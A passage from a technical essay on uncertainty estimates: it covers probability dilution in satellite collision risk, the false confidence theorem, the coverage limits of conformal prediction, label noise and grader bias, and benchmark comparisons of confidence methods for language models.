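
If the user can recognise the group beforehand, they can fix this by working out the break-even share for each group separately. Checking all of this group's answers would raise the overall average gain from 0.80 to 0.95, so the fairer policy is also more efficient here. If nobody can recognise the group, those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. But this answers the objection only if they actually pay, and no payment makes up for some losses, such as a death.

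### How poor tracking can make a collision look unlikely

Satellite operators have been arguing about a failure of this kind since at least 2005. When a satellite is due to pass close to another object, its operator must decide whether to move it. Operators normally use the probability of collision as a guide, and typically move the satellite if that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. But the probability can be low either because the objects will clearly miss each other or because their positions are very uncertain.

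Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain how this happens. Analysts work in the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. Tracking data provide an estimate of where one object will pass relative to the other, and a standard deviation for the error in that estimate. The analyst centers a bell curve of probability on the estimate. The objects collide if the true position lies inside a small circle with their combined radius. The computed collision probability is the part of the bell curve inside this circle.

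If the standard deviation *S* is the same in every direction and several times the combined radius *R*, and the estimated miss distance is *D*, the probability is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\; e^{-D^2/(2S^2)}$$

For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres, this gives roughly the following results.

| Standard deviation | Computed probability of collision | Decision at 1 in 10,000 |
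|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 140,000 | Stay |
| 141 m | 1 in 1,100 | Move |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 | Stay |

With a standard deviation of 50 metres, almost all of the bell curve lies well away from the circle. As the standard deviation grows, more of the curve reaches the circle, and the exponential factor rises. The probability peaks when the standard deviation is about 0.7 times the estimated miss distance. Beyond that, the curve mostly flattens. Doubling the standard deviation spreads the same probability over four times the area, so a circle of fixed size contains about a quarter as much. Analysts call this probability dilution. With a standard deviation of 1,000 metres, the computed probability would be about 1 in 20,000 even if the best estimate were a direct hit.

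Real randomness in a satellite's orbit can make a collision less likely, but worse tracking data cannot, because they don't move the satellite. Balch and colleagues imagine a satellite on a collision course whose operator can only fire a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A stronger push would lower the chance of a collision.

They also calculated how often a real head-on collision would trigger a warning at a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA's collision-avoidance team used for high-risk cases. The chance of a warning is 91% when the standard deviation is 10 times the combined radius, 65% at 20 times, and zero above about 34 times. For a combined radius of 5 metres, there is no chance of a warning while the standard deviation is above about 170 metres, and they report that uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres. By the same formula, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 raises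 that limit to about 350 metres.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond satellites to any method that turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Any such method will give some false claim at least 99% probability in at least 95% of repetitions of the measurement, and the same holds for any other percentages below 100%. They call this false confidence.

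To prove this, suppose a room is at exactly 20 degrees and someone estimates its temperature from noisy readings. A continuous distribution puts very little probability on a very narrow interval around 20. The claim that the temperature lies outside that interval is false, but it gets nearly all the probability. More readings don't remove the problem, because a narrower interval will always reproduce it. The cause is that probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the analyst doesn't assign to "collision" goes to "no collision", and none can be left unassigned to express ignorance.

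The theorem can seem trivial when put this way, since nobody needs to know whether a room is within a millionth of a degree of 20. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) concedes that the theorem proves only that such claims exist, and says this is partly why most statisticians haven't taken it very seriously. He then identifies some less trivial examples, which are roughly claims that the unknown lies outside a convex region (one with no dents or holes) when it is on the region's edge. In one example, the unknown is a point in a plane at distance 1 from the origin, and the false claim that it is farther away always gets a probability above 0.6.

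"No collision" is a claim of this shape, because it places the true position outside a circle. Claims with a straight boundary, such as the claim that a quantity is greater than zero, are generally safe. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) adds that the truth can lie in a small region as well as a large one, so a method shouldn't become unreliable just because a region is small.

Balch and colleagues say that analysts must judge case by case whether the affected claims matter to anyone. Those claims obviously matter for satellites. The theorem concerns continuous quantities that analysts infer from data and usually never observe, so it does not apply directly to a language model's score for a single answer. Researchers can check whether an answer is right and compare the scores with the results.

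### Does dilution matter in practice?

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (2019), Hejduk, Snow and Newman of NASA's collision-avoidance team recommended treating a diluted probability like any other. They compared the situation to knowing only that two cars are parked somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, although better information might show that they are. Manoeuvres also carry risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt a satellite's work. Operators already accept the danger from about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite, because it is too small to track, so the team saw no reason to treat a badly tracked object much more cautiously than an untracked one.

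The disagreement comes partly from counting different cases. Balch and colleagues ask how often an operator would miss a collision that is going to happen, while the NASA team considers all close approaches, nearly all of which are harmless. A probability of 1 in 20,000 could be about right as an average over many poorly tracked pairs and still be useless for the one pair that collides.

The standard calculation of collision probability may not be accurate even on average. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that it assumes every miss distance and direction was equally likely before tracking began. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but nobody has measured how often each one occurs, so the probabilities may not match the long-run frequency of collisions. They don't conclude that operators must abandon the calculation. But even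 a perfectly calibrated probability is useless as a warning if poor tracking keeps it below the threshold whether or not the objects are going to collide.

Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, counted how often dilution could change a decision. They used NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023 for 28 spacecraft in two altitude bands. For each diluted case, they calculated the maximum probability, which is the highest value that any smaller uncertainty would give at the same estimated miss distance. They also tested a version of Balch and colleagues' proposed alternative. In this method, an analyst draws a region around each object's estimated position that is very likely to contain its true position, and the operator moves the satellite if the regions overlap. If the error model is right, this limits the chance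 of missing a collision, however poor the tracking is.

| Cases per spacecraft per year, half a day before closest approach | 600–800 km | 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Computed probability above 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 8.06 |
| Only the maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.13 | 3.88 |
| Uncertainty regions overlap | 75 | 248 |

Acting on the maximum probability would therefore roughly double manoeuvres in the higher band and increase them by about half in the lower one. Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle this increase, but not the 75 or 248 manoeuvres a year that the overlap rule would require. In about 70% of the extra cases in the higher band and 80% in the lower one, a collision would have produced at least 100 pieces of trackable debris. A manoeuvre burdens the operator, while debris endangers everyone's satellites, so the worries about high stakes and unfairness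 both apply.

We can't tell from the records how many collisions the current policy would miss, because collisions almost never happen, and when an operator moves a satellite, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Hejduk and Snow describe how Sweetser and colleagues get around this by assuming a direct hit and calculating how often the computed probability would lead to a manoeuvre. If it would do so 90% of the time, a lifetime collision risk of 4 in 10,000 falls to 4 in 100,000. This is the strongest form of the argument for relying on accuracy in typical cases, since a policy that misses one collision in ten still removes most of the risk. But the 90% is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on how good the tracking is.

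The share of diluted cases may also change over time. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues expected a new US Air Force radar, the Space Fence, to multiply the number of catalogued objects by three to ten. Only one sensor would track most of the new objects, so a larger share of cases would probably be diluted. They warned that doubling the number of manoeuvres on top of such growth would be untenable.

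The two sides have since moved closer together. Hejduk is a co-author of *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025), which states that dilution creates "false confidence that a conjunction is safe when it is not" and proposes testing whether the data rule out a dangerously small miss distance. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) reports that the standard probability is systematically lower than the result of such a test. But a more cautious measure will usually lead to more manoeuvres, and any replacement still has to justify them.

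### When the typical-case defence holds

Accuracy in typical cases can outweigh failure in unusual ones only if failures are rare enough and the loss from each is limited. The user doesn't need to know the exact share of failures, but must be confident that, among the cases where they will act on the score, it is below the break-even share, at which losses from failures equal gains from typical cases. This is difficult when the break-even share is 1%, because an ordinary sample contains few failures. The loss must be limited because a single disaster can outweigh the gains from thousands of typical cases. Users can sometimes limit the loss themselves, for example by acting on a score alone only when they can undo the action.

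The defence also needs a fallback or a way to tell when a case falls outside the range where the method works. If users can identify such cases, they can handle them another way, and only the failures they miss count towards the share. Satellite operators can do this because the standard deviation is an input to the calculation and shows when a probability is diluted. Satcat's *Pc Dilution*, a guide to a commercial tracking service, describes software that flags diluted cases and reports the maximum probability as a fallback. If that exceeds the threshold, Satcat recommends moving the satellite, and it suggests extra tracking to reduce the uncertainty. Operators can still miss some failures, since Hejduk and Snow warn that questionable tracking and poor space-weather forecasts can cause errors that the stated uncertainty doesn't fully include.

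A fallback can also work without a warning. A second person who reviews every contract before anyone signs it will catch some confident mistakes, even if nothing marks them as unusual. The user in the selection example has no such help, because the 20 wrong answers look like the best ones. If the loss from a wrong answer is at most 10, accepting answers above 0.95 is still reasonable as long as fewer than about 8% of them are unusual. If the user can't put a limit on either the loss or the share of unusual answers, checking everything is safer.

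## What a sample of labelled cases can establish

We have to compare a method's output with the right answers to find out how often it fails. A case is labelled if its right answer is on record, and a typical sample has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled cases. We can learn a lot about averages from a sample of this size, but much less about individual cases or rare failures. Conformal prediction, a way of building sets of candidate answers, shows this difference unusually clearly because its guarantee has a very short proof.

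### Conformal prediction with 99 films

Suppose a model gives a probability to each of 20 directors for any film, and we have 99 films that it didn't see in training, along with their true directors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the commonest version of the method. For a target of 90% coverage, it works like this:

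1. For each of the 99 films, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true director from 1. The result, which we can call the misfit, is near 0 if the model favoured the right name and near 1 if it didn't.
2. Sort the 99 misfits and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new film, work out what the misfit would be for each of the 20 directors, and include everyone at or below the cut-off. Here that means everyone with a probability of at least 0.15.

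If the model gives Fincher 0.70, Coppola 0.20 and nobody else more than 0.05, the set is Fincher and Coppola.

The proof is about ranks. Put the new film's true misfit together with the other 99. If the new film is like the others, its misfit is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and 90 of those ranks put it at or below the cut-off. The set therefore contains the true director with a probability of 90%. For a sample of $n$ cases and an error rate $\alpha$ (0.1 here), the cut-off is the misfit with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, and

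$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the truth}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit assumes that no two misfits are equal.

The proof holds however bad the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a misfit that is random noise. With 20 directors, each set would then contain about 18 names picked at random, which gives 90% coverage but is useless.

The proof requires the new case to be like the sample. Specifically, the labelled cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Suppose the sets contain the right name for 95% of well-known films and 45% of obscure ones. If one film in ten is obscure, as in the sample, coverage is 90%. At the film archive described earlier, where four in five questions concern obscure films, it would be 55%.

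### Two kinds of average

The 90% is an average over both new cases and the possible samples of labelled cases. A user has only one sample, and its cut-off may be too low by chance. With 99 cases, true coverage is below 90% for about 46% of samples, and between 83% and 95% for 95% of samples. Coverage follows a beta distribution across samples, which narrows as the sample size grows. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends about 1,000 cases for a 90% target, because coverage then has a 96% chance of being between 88% and 92%. Checking the result on a second, finite sample adds more randomness, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out.

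A stricter cut-off guards against an unlucky sample but makes the sets larger. If the user takes the 95th smallest misfit instead of the 90th, there is a 97% chance that true coverage is at least 90%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the general rule. With 999 cases, aiming for about 91.5% coverage is enough.

Coverage is an average over new cases, which is a more serious problem because a larger sample doesn't remove it. A method with 90% coverage overall can have 0% coverage on one case in twenty and about 94.7% on the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with a range that is right for 95% of patients. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are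 right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

This matters for the break-even share in the previous section. A method can meet a 90% guarantee and still always fail in 5% of cases, which is too many for a user who can tolerate failure in only 1%.

Trying to make prediction sets small can concentrate the misses in unusual cases. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) illustrates this by predicting one quantity from another when the two are unrelated and each follows a standard bell curve. The sensible prediction is the same interval every time, but the smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a circle. An interval cut from that circle has about 97% coverage when the first quantity is average, narrows as the first quantity becomes more unusual, and is empty for the most extreme 3% of cases.

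The version with 99 films has the same tendency. Angelopoulos and Bates say that it gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They recommend a different misfit, which adds up the candidates' probabilities, starting with the highest, until it reaches the true one. This usually spreads the misses more evenly, but the guarantee is no stronger.

People often mistake conformal prediction's average coverage for a guarantee about each case. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of thinking that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth in the case at hand. The difference matters to a cautious user who prepares for the worst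 case in each set. Simeone notes that the strongest protection for such a user requires coverage for each observation, while conformal prediction provides coverage only on average.

### Why no sample can guarantee coverage case by case

A method can't remedy this by guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual case unless it makes further assumptions or its sets are too large to use. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman.

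The proof compares two worlds in which the sample would almost certainly be the same. Suppose a method answers a question about who directed an obscure film with the set {Fincher}. A second world is identical except that the right answer is Tarantino for a tiny group of similar questions, perhaps one in a million, including this one. A sample of 1,000 cases has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and gives the same set, which in the second world is wrong for the whole group.

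A guarantee without assumptions must hold in the second world too, so the set must include Tarantino at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for every other name, so the sets must contain at least 18 of the 20 directors on average, just as they would with random noise. If the answer is a number, the intervals must have infinite expected length.

The theorem doesn't apply to a case that has a nonzero chance of recurring exactly, because one can collect many copies of it and measure how often the method is right. Text is discrete, so strictly speaking every possible question to a language model is an exception. But the argument works almost as well for any question too rare to appear in the sample, and most long questions are that rare.

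The same difficulty affects confidence scores. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome in an individual case. When the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that average is the chance that the answer is right. So without further assumptions, no amount of labelled data can determine that chance for a question asked only once.

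One such assumption is that similar cases behave similarly. Lei and Wasserman show that, if the probabilities change smoothly from one case to the next, a suitable method approaches case-by-case coverage as the sample grows. The assumption may be reasonable for blood pressure and age, but it is harder to defend for a language model, where questions with nearly the same wording can have different answers.

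Perhaps coverage need not hold case by case, and 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population would be enough. A simple way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then only 0.5% of all cases are misses, and even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group has 5% misses. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better, because "every group" includes groups that nobody could describe in advance. One such group is made up of the cases that the method gets wrong, and a finite sample can't rule it out. The drawback can be severe, since a set with 99.5% coverage is often much larger than one with 95%.

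### Guarantees for named groups

A guarantee is achievable for each group that someone names in advance. The method is the same as before, except that each group has its own cut-off, taken from the labelled cases in that group. Each possible right answer can also have its own cut-off. This works even though the right answer to a new case is unknown, because the method tests each candidate answer against that candidate's cut-off.

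Vovk tried this on a standard collection of 4,601 messages, some of them spam. He trained a classifier on 2,602 of them, used 999 to set the cut-off for a 5% error rate, and tested the sets on the remaining 1,000. He averaged the results over eight random splits.

| | One cut-off for all messages | Separate cut-offs for email and spam |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors on ordinary email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
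| Errors on spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets that contain both answers | 0.41% | 1.15% |

With a single cut-off, the overall error rate was near its target, but errors were two and a half times as common on spam as on ordinary email. Separate cut-offs for spam and ordinary email made the two rates nearly equal. They also produced more sets that contained both answers and so didn't classify the email, although such sets were still rare.

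The correction adjusts error rates only for the groups that someone specifies. With the single cut-off, the classifier made errors on 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of those with many. Vovk could have corrected this difference too, but only after thinking to group messages by their number of dollar signs.

The main drawback is the amount of labelled data needed. Vovk suggests at least about 100 labelled cases per group. The method is uninformative below a minimum number of cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage. With 8 cases, the required rank is 9 and there is no ninth misfit, so the set has to include every answer. For 99% coverage, the minimum is 99. If a group makes up one case in a thousand, a random sample needs about 99,000 cases to contain 99 from that group. A developer who can recognise the group beforehand can look for its members directly, for example by labelling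 99 questions about obscure films and none about *Fight Club*.

Groups may also overlap. For a question about an obscure film that is also in Finnish, Barber and colleagues would calculate a cut-off for obscure films and one for Finnish, then use the more cautious of the two. This is always valid, but the sets grow as the collection of groups becomes richer. Suppose a patient wants coverage over everyone similar to them, where similarity depends on *d* measurements. For such groups, each at least a tenth of the population, Barber and colleagues show that the sets stay close to the smallest possible if *d* is well below

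$$\frac{0.1\,n}{(\log n)^2}$$

up to a constant that they don't specify. With 10,000 labelled cases this is only about 12. At the other extreme, if *d* is more than about twice the number of labelled cases, the guarantee is no better than aiming for 99.5% overall. Software often represents a text by several thousand numbers, so a guarantee for "all similar questions" may well be out of reach with 1,000 cases.

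*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another intermediate form, which replaces groups with weights. A developer could weight each film from 0 to 1 by how obscure it is and require the weighted average of the coverage error to be zero. This avoids drawing an arbitrary line between well-known and obscure films, but the developer still has to suspect that obscurity matters.

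### An imaging study that settles for the average

In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) tested five methods that reconstruct a sharp picture from a blurred one and report a region that should contain the true picture with a stated probability. They blurred small photographs of animals and vehicles, added noise, and checked whether each original lay inside the region. They did this 2,500 times for each method, which took about 1,100 hours on graphics processors. They measured error as the difference between the share of originals inside the regions and the stated probability. This share is an average, and they chose it knowing that errors can cancel in an average.

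| Method | Stated 80% | Stated 90% | Stated 99.9% | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random field | 0% | 0% | 0.08% | 30.1 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 |
| Convex model learned from data | 91.2% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 32.0 |
| Denoising network | 89.6% | 90.7% | 94.7% | 33.0 |
| Diffusion model | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 43.0 |

The diffusion model produced by far the best pictures, but its regions almost never contained the original, so good answers evidently don't indicate good uncertainty estimates.

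Thong and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do very badly on some or even all blurred pictures and still get a good result if its errors average out. They argue that this is not yet a major issue in imaging, because current methods often overestimate or underestimate uncertainty by a wide margin.

This is a sound reason for rejecting methods. A method that achieves 0% against a stated 90% has failed on every type of picture, so a breakdown by type wouldn't change the verdict, and the average is much easier to measure than anything finer. But the argument no longer works once a method passes. Two of the five methods came within two percentage points of the 90% target, so their averages could already have reflected errors that cancelled out.

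The table contains a hint that errors cancelled. The denoising network's 90% regions missed 9.3% of originals, and its 99.9% regions missed 5.3%. The larger regions contain the smaller ones, so more than half of the misses at 90% were also misses at 99.9%. If the stated probabilities were right, only one in a hundred of the misses at 90% would also be a miss at 99.9%. The most likely explanation is that the regions are too large for most pictures and far too small for about one in twenty, which makes the average miss rate look right at 90%. Averages can't confirm this, because all the regions could also be wrong in the same way. Sorting the results by a visible feature, such as the amount of fine detail, would begin to test it.

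Thong and colleagues say that conformal prediction could correct the average coverage of any of these methods but wouldn't improve the underlying model. After that correction, average coverage would no longer be a useful test, because every method would pass.

### How precisely a sample measures calibration

Calibration has the same problem with averages, and measuring it involves sampling error too. Suppose answers with a score of 0.9 really are right 90% of the time, and a researcher has 100 of them. The standard error of the observed accuracy is

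$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

so 95% of such samples will show an accuracy within about 6 percentage points of the truth, between 84% and 96%. A user whose decision threshold is 0.9 can't tell from this sample which side of it the answers are on. Getting within 1 point takes about 3,500 answers with that score. In the earlier example where a score of 0.95 meant 92% and left some users worse off, there were 500 answers in that group. Their accuracy would be uncertain by 2.4 points, so a real sample of that size would only just reveal the problem.

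Calibration error combines many such estimates, and the noise in them doesn't average out because the formula uses the absolute size of each gap. A chance gap of 3 points in either direction adds to the total. If a perfectly calibrated method gives 2,000 answers spread evenly over 20 bins, its measured calibration error will be about 0.03 on average, although the true value is zero. The 0.251 that Matta and colleagues measured on 1,500 questions is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a difference of 0.01 between two methods might well be.

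Using fewer bins reduces the noise but introduces the opposite bias, because more real errors cancel within each bin. Using more bins adds false errors. If every score is slightly different and each bin contains only one answer, scores between 1/3 and 2/3 produce gaps of at least 1/3 however large the sample is, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers two requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is testable if a modest sample is enough to estimate it roughly, and actionable if it limits how much anyone can lose by acting on the scores instead of reinterpreting them. Calibration decision loss, one of the worst-case measures described earlier, is actionable but not testable. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can meet both requirements if users take every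 score exactly at face value.

The forecaster who published 50.001% before every wet day and 49.999% before every dry day put all the useful information into tiny differences. Another forecaster might publish values just as close to 50%, but with meaningless differences. If no value occurs twice, a sample can't show that the differences are meaningless in general, because some rule for predicting wet or dry days from the values will always fit the sample perfectly.

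Asking users to round the scores avoids this problem. Bairaktari and colleagues propose soft-binned calibration decision loss, a measure that first rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid. A coarser grid increases rounding error but reveals less miscalibration, so the measure uses the grid at which the two are about equal. Users then round the scores in the same way before they act. Halving the error in estimating this measure takes roughly four times as many labelled cases, compared with roughly eight times as many for ordinary binned calibration error. In most of their experimental settings, the new measure also varied least from sample to sample.

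Cutoff calibration error, an alternative from Rossellini and colleagues, is equally easy to estimate but only protects users against errors that preserve the order of the scores. It could miss cases where predictions scored 0.6 are right more often than predictions scored 0.8.

When the stakes are high, the new measure's guarantee is still rather loose. A user's expected loss from miscalibration is at most four times the product of the measure and the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If that difference is 10 and the measure is 0.05, the bound is 2 per answer, while the user would lose only 1 per answer by checking them all. The actual loss from miscalibration may be much smaller, but the user can't be sure that it is.

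### Failures too rare to appear

The argument for accepting a method that sometimes fails depended on an upper limit on its failure rate, so a user may not need an accurate estimate of calibration. Often the sample contains no failures, and the user then has to judge how reassuring that is.

If the true failure rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is about 5%. So a user who sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of samples. In general, when there are no failures, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so for 3,000 cases it is about 0.1%.

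| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

For a user whose break-even share of failures is 1%, 300 cases without a failure are only just enough to be confident that the actual share is acceptable. To be confident that it would still be acceptable if it doubled, the user needs 600 cases without a failure.

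The sample must consist of cases where the user would act on the score. In the earlier selection example, 220 of 1,000 answers passed a threshold of 0.99, so collecting 300 passing answers means asking roughly 1,360 questions. Only those 300 need labels, which helps when labelling costs more than generating answers. The sample must also contain only cases that were not used to develop the method. If a developer finds two failures, fixes them and reruns the same 300 cases, a result with no failures proves very little, because the developer has fitted the method to those cases.

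Showing that the rarest and worst failures are rare enough takes an impractically large sample. The extreme losses in the previous section occurred about once in 50,000 cases. Showing that something happens less often than that takes 150,000 cases without one, and more if the population changes while the cases are being collected.

### Wrong labels and biased graders

So far the labels have been right. Suppose instead that 5% of them, chosen at random, are the wrong way round, so that the record marks some right answers as wrong and some wrong ones as right. If a method's most confident answers are right 99% of the time, their apparent accuracy is

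$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.941$$

or about 94%. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 therefore looks overconfident by 5 points. Anyone who recalibrated on this sample would lower the score to 0.94, and a user with a threshold of 0.95 would start checking answers that are nearly always right. Collecting more labels of the same quality only makes the wrong figure more precise.

Random label errors pull every accuracy towards 50%, so they do the most damage at the extremes. A true accuracy of 60% appears as 59%. If the share of wrong labels *f* is known, the effect can be reversed:

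$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{apparent accuracy} - f}{1 - 2f}$$

But when accuracy is high, the correction is very sensitive to *f*. With an apparent accuracy of 94.1%, an *f* of 5% gives a true accuracy of 99%, while an *f* of 4% gives 97.9%. One percentage point of uncertainty in *f* therefore roughly doubles the estimated failure rate, from 1% to 2.1%.

It is usually better to recheck the apparent failures. Among 1,000 of these answers, about 59 would be apparent failures, of which 49 or 50 would be label errors and only 9 or 10 real. Checking 59 answers carefully takes much less work than relabelling all 1,000, and it removes nearly all of the error here. It misses wrong answers labelled as right, but at these rates the expected number of those is less than one.

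Wrong labels also affect conformal prediction, but they make it more cautious. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the target is 99% coverage, the prediction sets must cover most of the wrong labels too, and may become very large.

Labelling errors that aren't random are worse than random ones. Researchers who test language models on thousands of free-form answers rarely read them all, so they use automatic graders. Some graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a second language model to judge the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) showed that such graders can distort comparisons between uncertainty methods when the same thing biases both the grader and the confidence score. The paper's main example is answer length.

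The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to be lower for long answers. A grader that counts shared words may also mark a long answer down for containing extra words, even if it is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each kind are right. A score that depends only on length then has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. If the grader wrongly rejects half of the right long answers, apparent accuracy stays at 80% for short answers but falls to 40% for long ones, and the AUROC of the same uninformative score rises to 0.71.

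Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders and found length biases that interacted with those of the uncertainty methods in this way. Language models acting as judges were the least affected by length, so they are the better choice in that respect.

A judge of this kind can still share other errors with the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar text. In the selection example, 20 confident answers were wrong because the training text repeated the same mistakes. If the judge had learned 15 of those mistakes too, it would mark those answers as right. The measured error rate among answers given with confidence above 0.99 would then be 2.7% instead of the true 9.5%.

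## What benchmark comparisons of language models find

Researchers usually compare uncertainty methods on public benchmarks, whose questions have known answers. A language model answers a few hundred or a few thousand of the questions, a grader marks each response, and each method gives it a score. They then summarise how well the scores match the marks, with a measure such as AUROC, calibration error or the accuracy when the model answers only a given share of the questions.

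The benchmark's questions therefore define the typical case. Five benchmarks come up repeatedly.

| Benchmark | One case | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | A trivia question with an answer of a few words | Compares the response with a reference answer |
| CoQA | A question in a conversation about a text | Compares the response with a reference answer |
| MMLU | A multiple-choice question from one of many subjects | Checks the chosen option |
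| GSM8K | A grade-school maths word problem | Checks the final number |
| HumanEval | One of 164 hand-written Python programming problems | Runs tests on the code |

None of these datasets is a sample of what people ask chatbots. TriviaQA dates from 2017 and GSM8K from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

### A cheap method that is hard to beat

LM-Polygraph is a software framework that runs many uncertainty methods under the same conditions. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 28 methods and variants on two models whose token probabilities they could read. Their graders often gave marks between 0 and 1, and AUROC would have required an arbitrary cut-off between right and wrong. They used the prediction rejection ratio instead. To calculate it, one withholds the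 responses one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under that curve, then

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A method that withholds the worst responses first has a ratio of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a ratio of 0. A negative ratio means the method tends to withhold the better responses. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

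| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Average similarity of sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Probability of "True" | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Best of the 28 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Worst of the 28 | −0.11 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.34 |

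No method had a higher average over the four tasks than the probability of the whole answer, which is simple and needs no extra computation. Claim-conditioned probability matched that average and did somewhat better on maths. It swaps each token for the model's most likely alternatives and calculates how much of their total probability belongs to those that preserve the meaning.

The simple method does much worse on long answers, probably because a long answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only a small share of the probability. Across all tasks and both models, its ratio fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for outputs of more than 210 characters. The similarity method scored 0.64 and 0.63 on the same two groups. On text summaries, most methods based on token probabilities were no better than chance.

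Reported confidence did well on some tasks and badly on others. With GPT-4o-mini, the best method of asking for confidence scored 0.44 on MMLU, while the best method of comparing sampled answers scored 0.32. On CoQA, asking for confidence scored only 0.28, while comparing sampled answers scored 0.36. Vashurin and colleagues point out that multiple-choice answers are very short and come from a fixed list, so there is little variation between samples to compare.

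### Twenty-one methods on three tasks

In June 2026, Ou and colleagues published a comparison of 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval. They tested four small open models (two from Qwen3 and two from Llama 3.2) and the commercial service for DeepSeek-V3, where they could apply only seven of the methods. In the main test, which covered 16 methods, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The highest and lowest AUROC on each task were as follows.

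| Task | Highest AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86, probability of "True", Qwen3-4B | 0.45, BSDetector, Llama-3.2-1B |
| GSM8K | 0.81, BSDetector, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.35, BSDetector, Qwen3-1.7B |
| HumanEval | 0.76, BSDetector, Qwen3-4B | 0.36, probability of "True", Llama-3.2-1B |

All six results come from the same two methods. BSDetector combines agreement among sampled answers with the model's own assessment of its answer. It was both the best and the worst method on GSM8K, depending on the model. With Qwen3-1.7B, it was also the best method on TriviaQA. A developer using that model might have chosen BSDetector because of the TriviaQA result, but on maths it did worse than random scores.

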